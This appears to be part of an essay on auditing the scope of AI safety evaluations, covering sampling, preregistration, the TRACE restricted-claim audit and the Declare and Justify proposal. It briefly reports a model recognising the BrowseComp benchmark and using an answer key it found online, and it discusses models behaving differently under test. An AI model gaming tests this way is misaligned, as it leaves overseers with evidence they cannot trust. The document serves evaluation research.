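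An AI reviewer would need a similar measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model under test. One option is to run an older model on both the developer's test prompts and a random sample of real prompts. If the older model gives harmful answers to 0.3% of the test prompts and 1.2% of the real ones, the test prompts are probably easier in some way. This would be a reason to investigate, but not to scale the new model's results by the same ratio, because different prompts may be difficult for the new model.

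After release, reviewers can also compare the harm rate in the test with the rate in actual use. OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates, so a twofold gap would be weak evidence of a narrowed scope. A developer can shrink the gap by recording fewer incidents or by choosing a favorable comparison, as Tesla did when it compared its cars' crashes in which airbags deployed with other cars' crashes that required a tow truck.

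### Tests of the excluded conditions

The most direct check is for the reviewer to choose test cases from the conditions the developer left out. To estimate a harm rate, the reviewer should draw these cases at random from real use, because deliberately difficult cases can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The reviewer also needs the product with its usual settings, the developer's scoring rule, and people who can check the automated judge's decisions in each language.

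Kaur provides formulas for calculating in advance how many prompts a test needs. To keep the chatbot's overall failure rate within the 0.5% limit, its failure rate in other languages can be no higher than 0.95%. If 314 random prompts in those languages produced no failures, the reviewer could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate there was below 0.95%.

The chatbot's true failure rate is 2%, so it would probably fail about six of them. Six failures would be compatible with a rate from about 0.7% to 4.1%, so the result would still be inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts and 20 failures, the range would be about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the English figure is treated as exact, the overall rate would then be between 0.6% and 1.35%, so even the lowest estimate would be above the limit.

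Sampling works poorly for very rare harms. If a harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean answers are weak evidence. Kaur recommends that regulators stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

A developer can interfere with this step by giving the reviewer a better-protected version of the product or by training the model on the reviewer's prompts. To guard against this, the reviewer can repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account and keep some of the prompts secret. Testing for dangerous content also requires secure storage for any harmful answers and permission from the developer, which might otherwise block the account.

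### Comparison with a registered scope

A registered scope is a dated plan that states the test conditions, the rules for excluding cases and the intended claim. If the chatbot developer's plan listed six languages and its system card covers one, the reviewer can ask for the results for the other five.

Standards for AI tests have begun to include registration. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether a public plan set out the scope, intended claims and criteria for excluding tasks before the developers finished building the evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires a developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

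Registration is useful only if it comes early enough. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* examined 136 trials with published protocols. Only 68 of them were registered before they began. For 120 trials, the researchers running them submitted the protocol to the journal after the trial had started, on average about 21 months after. A protocol submitted that late could describe whatever the researchers had already decided to keep.

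A mismatch between a plan and a result can also have an innocent cause. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* found that the main outcome in the registry matched the full protocol in only 92.3% of the cancer trials studied. Registry entries can be vague or out of date, and senior researchers often leave them to junior staff. The reviewer should ask for the full plan and its amendments before concluding that a developer changed the scope of the evaluation.

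Developers can also register on time but run private pilots first. If the pilots show that the chatbot is weak in Swahili, they can register an English-only scope and follow it exactly. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy for a related problem, in which researchers using a language model to analyse data adjust the prompt until they get the answer they want. Under their protocol, researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have adjusted the procedure to that model.

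They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food contained fewer calories, using records in which the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second. The figure was still at least 60% when they assumed that a researcher chose the set-up strategically. They also registered their own experiment, in which six of the seven set-ups that had misled the previous model did not mislead the next one.

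The result for the food task is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so many of the false findings might have disappeared by chance on a second attempt.

An AI developer could similarly register its safety test before training the next model. It then couldn't fit the scope to that model's quirks, but it could still leave out a weakness that persists from model to model. If all of its chatbots have been worse in Swahili, for example, it would know to leave Swahili out of the test. Reviewers could still find the omission by comparing the languages tested with those in the usage records.

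### TRACE and the restricted claim

After finding a gap, the reviewer has to decide what the developer can still claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) for cases in which a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. TRACE produces a restricted claim, which is a version of the developer's claim that the evidence supports.

The auditor first copies the original claim word for word. The auditor then records the behaviour, the scoring rule, the model version, the intended use, and whether the claim is about what the model can do or how often it does it.

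The auditor then builds a version of the test that resembles ordinary use, and independent raters try to tell the two versions apart. This produces a list of cues, such as exam-style formatting, that might reveal a test. The auditor runs the same model on both versions, measures the difference in behaviour, and removes the cues one at a time to see which matter. Someone with ordinary paid access to the model can do all of this. The auditor normally needs the developer's help only to search the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test.

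The final report puts the original and restricted claims side by side, with the reason for the change. It also lists settings, sample sizes, excluded cases and how much of the original test the auditor repeated. If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, the auditor marks the claim as undetermined and states what evidence would settle it.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, when it identified the benchmark, found the answer key online and used it. The restricted claim covers what the model achieved under those test conditions, but does not establish how well it does research for ordinary users.

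The chatbot's restricted claim might read: "In March, with filters on, 0.2% of single answers to English test prompts were harmful. No estimate is available for other languages or longer conversations."

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published accounts of past incidents, and they call for a first full audit with a developer. They also foresee "restricted-claim shopping", in which a developer keeps rewording a claim until it passes. Printing both the original and reworded claims shows how much the developer gave up, but readers still have to notice the difference. They suggest a public registry that gives each safety claim a number, so that later audits can revise the claim.

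### Declare and Justify

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind their tests and defend them before outside experts. For an existing model, they name three:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous tasks.
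- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

They add seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop. For the chatbot, the developer would have to state, for example, that "the failure rate in other languages is no higher than in English" and provide evidence for it. This is the kind of licensing assumption Pearl and Bareinboim asked for, and a reviewer could disprove it with a modest sample.

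Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development if a developer provides no list or defends it inadequately. They think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They do not see how anyone could currently justify them for harm by a model acting on its own, since the model might find routes to harm that no human had considered. Their standard, if applied strictly, could therefore stop work on advanced models even when every test had gone well. People are more likely to accept that burden of proof if they think the risk of catastrophe is high.

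Declared assumptions can also become boilerplate. A developer could list 50 of them, defend the easy ones at length and give the doubtful one a single sentence. Outside reviewers need enough time and independence to find the assumption that the conclusion depends on.

### Costs and the case for narrow tests

A full review takes a lot of work. The review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months and did not include new tests of the model. The public may also have to trust reviewers who saw evidence that the developer keeps confidential, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic. Publishing the audit method in detail also lets a developer train its model to pass the known checks.

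Demanding broad coverage might also discourage useful narrow tests. A university team with 75 prompts in one language can discover a serious fault, but it might not start if it had to cover every language and product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams will find its 33 guidelines hard to meet. It rejects a lighter version because strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, and instead recommends making compliance easier with templates, calculators and training.

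For safety tests, it is better to make the demands depend on the claim. The university team needs to describe its 75 prompts accurately and claim no more than they show. A developer that offers a product to everyone and calls it safe makes a much wider claim and should support it. Despite their strict standard, Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluators should run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, as long as nobody uses those tests to argue that a system is safe.

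Regulators should also avoid treating a narrow test more harshly than no test. Developers will publish less if publishing an English test result leads to months of questions and publishing nothing leads to none. A reviewer with little time can compare the conditions, find the largest untested group in the usage records and test a sample from it. For the chatbot, that would mean about 1,000 prompts in other languages.

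### Three decisions about the chatbot

The reviewer now knows that the chatbot fails in 0.2% of English conversations and about 2% of conversations in other languages. The overall failure rate is about 0.92%, which is above the limit of 0.5%. The developer and the regulator have three options.

To widen the test, the developer tests the missing languages and publishes a rate for each. This corrects the evidence but does not make the chatbot safer. The wider test shows that the chatbot exceeds the limit, so the developer would have to bring the rate in other languages below 0.95% and test again.

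The developer can narrow the claim from "0.2% of answers are harmful" to "0.2% of answers in English are harmful". The new claim is accurate, and it may be enough for a customer who will use the chatbot only in English. But it doesn't cover the 40% of use in other languages, so it can't show that the chatbot meets a limit on harm in actual use. Mukundan and colleagues add that, when a claim fails, institutions may need to reconsider decisions they based on it. For example, a hospital that bought the chatbot for Bengali-speaking patients because of the 0.2% figure should reconsider the purchase.

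**Restrict the use.** The developer blocks conversations in untested languages. The block doesn't have to be perfect. If a fraction L of those conversations gets through, the overall rate in percent is

(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × L × 2) / (0.6 + 0.4 × L)

This stays at or below 0.5% as long as L is no more than 0.3, so the filter must stop at least 70% of conversations in other languages. The reviewer can check that by sending some conversations in those languages. The restriction shuts out many of the product's users, some of whom may switch to a less safe chatbot. The developer can lift it one language at a time as test results come in.
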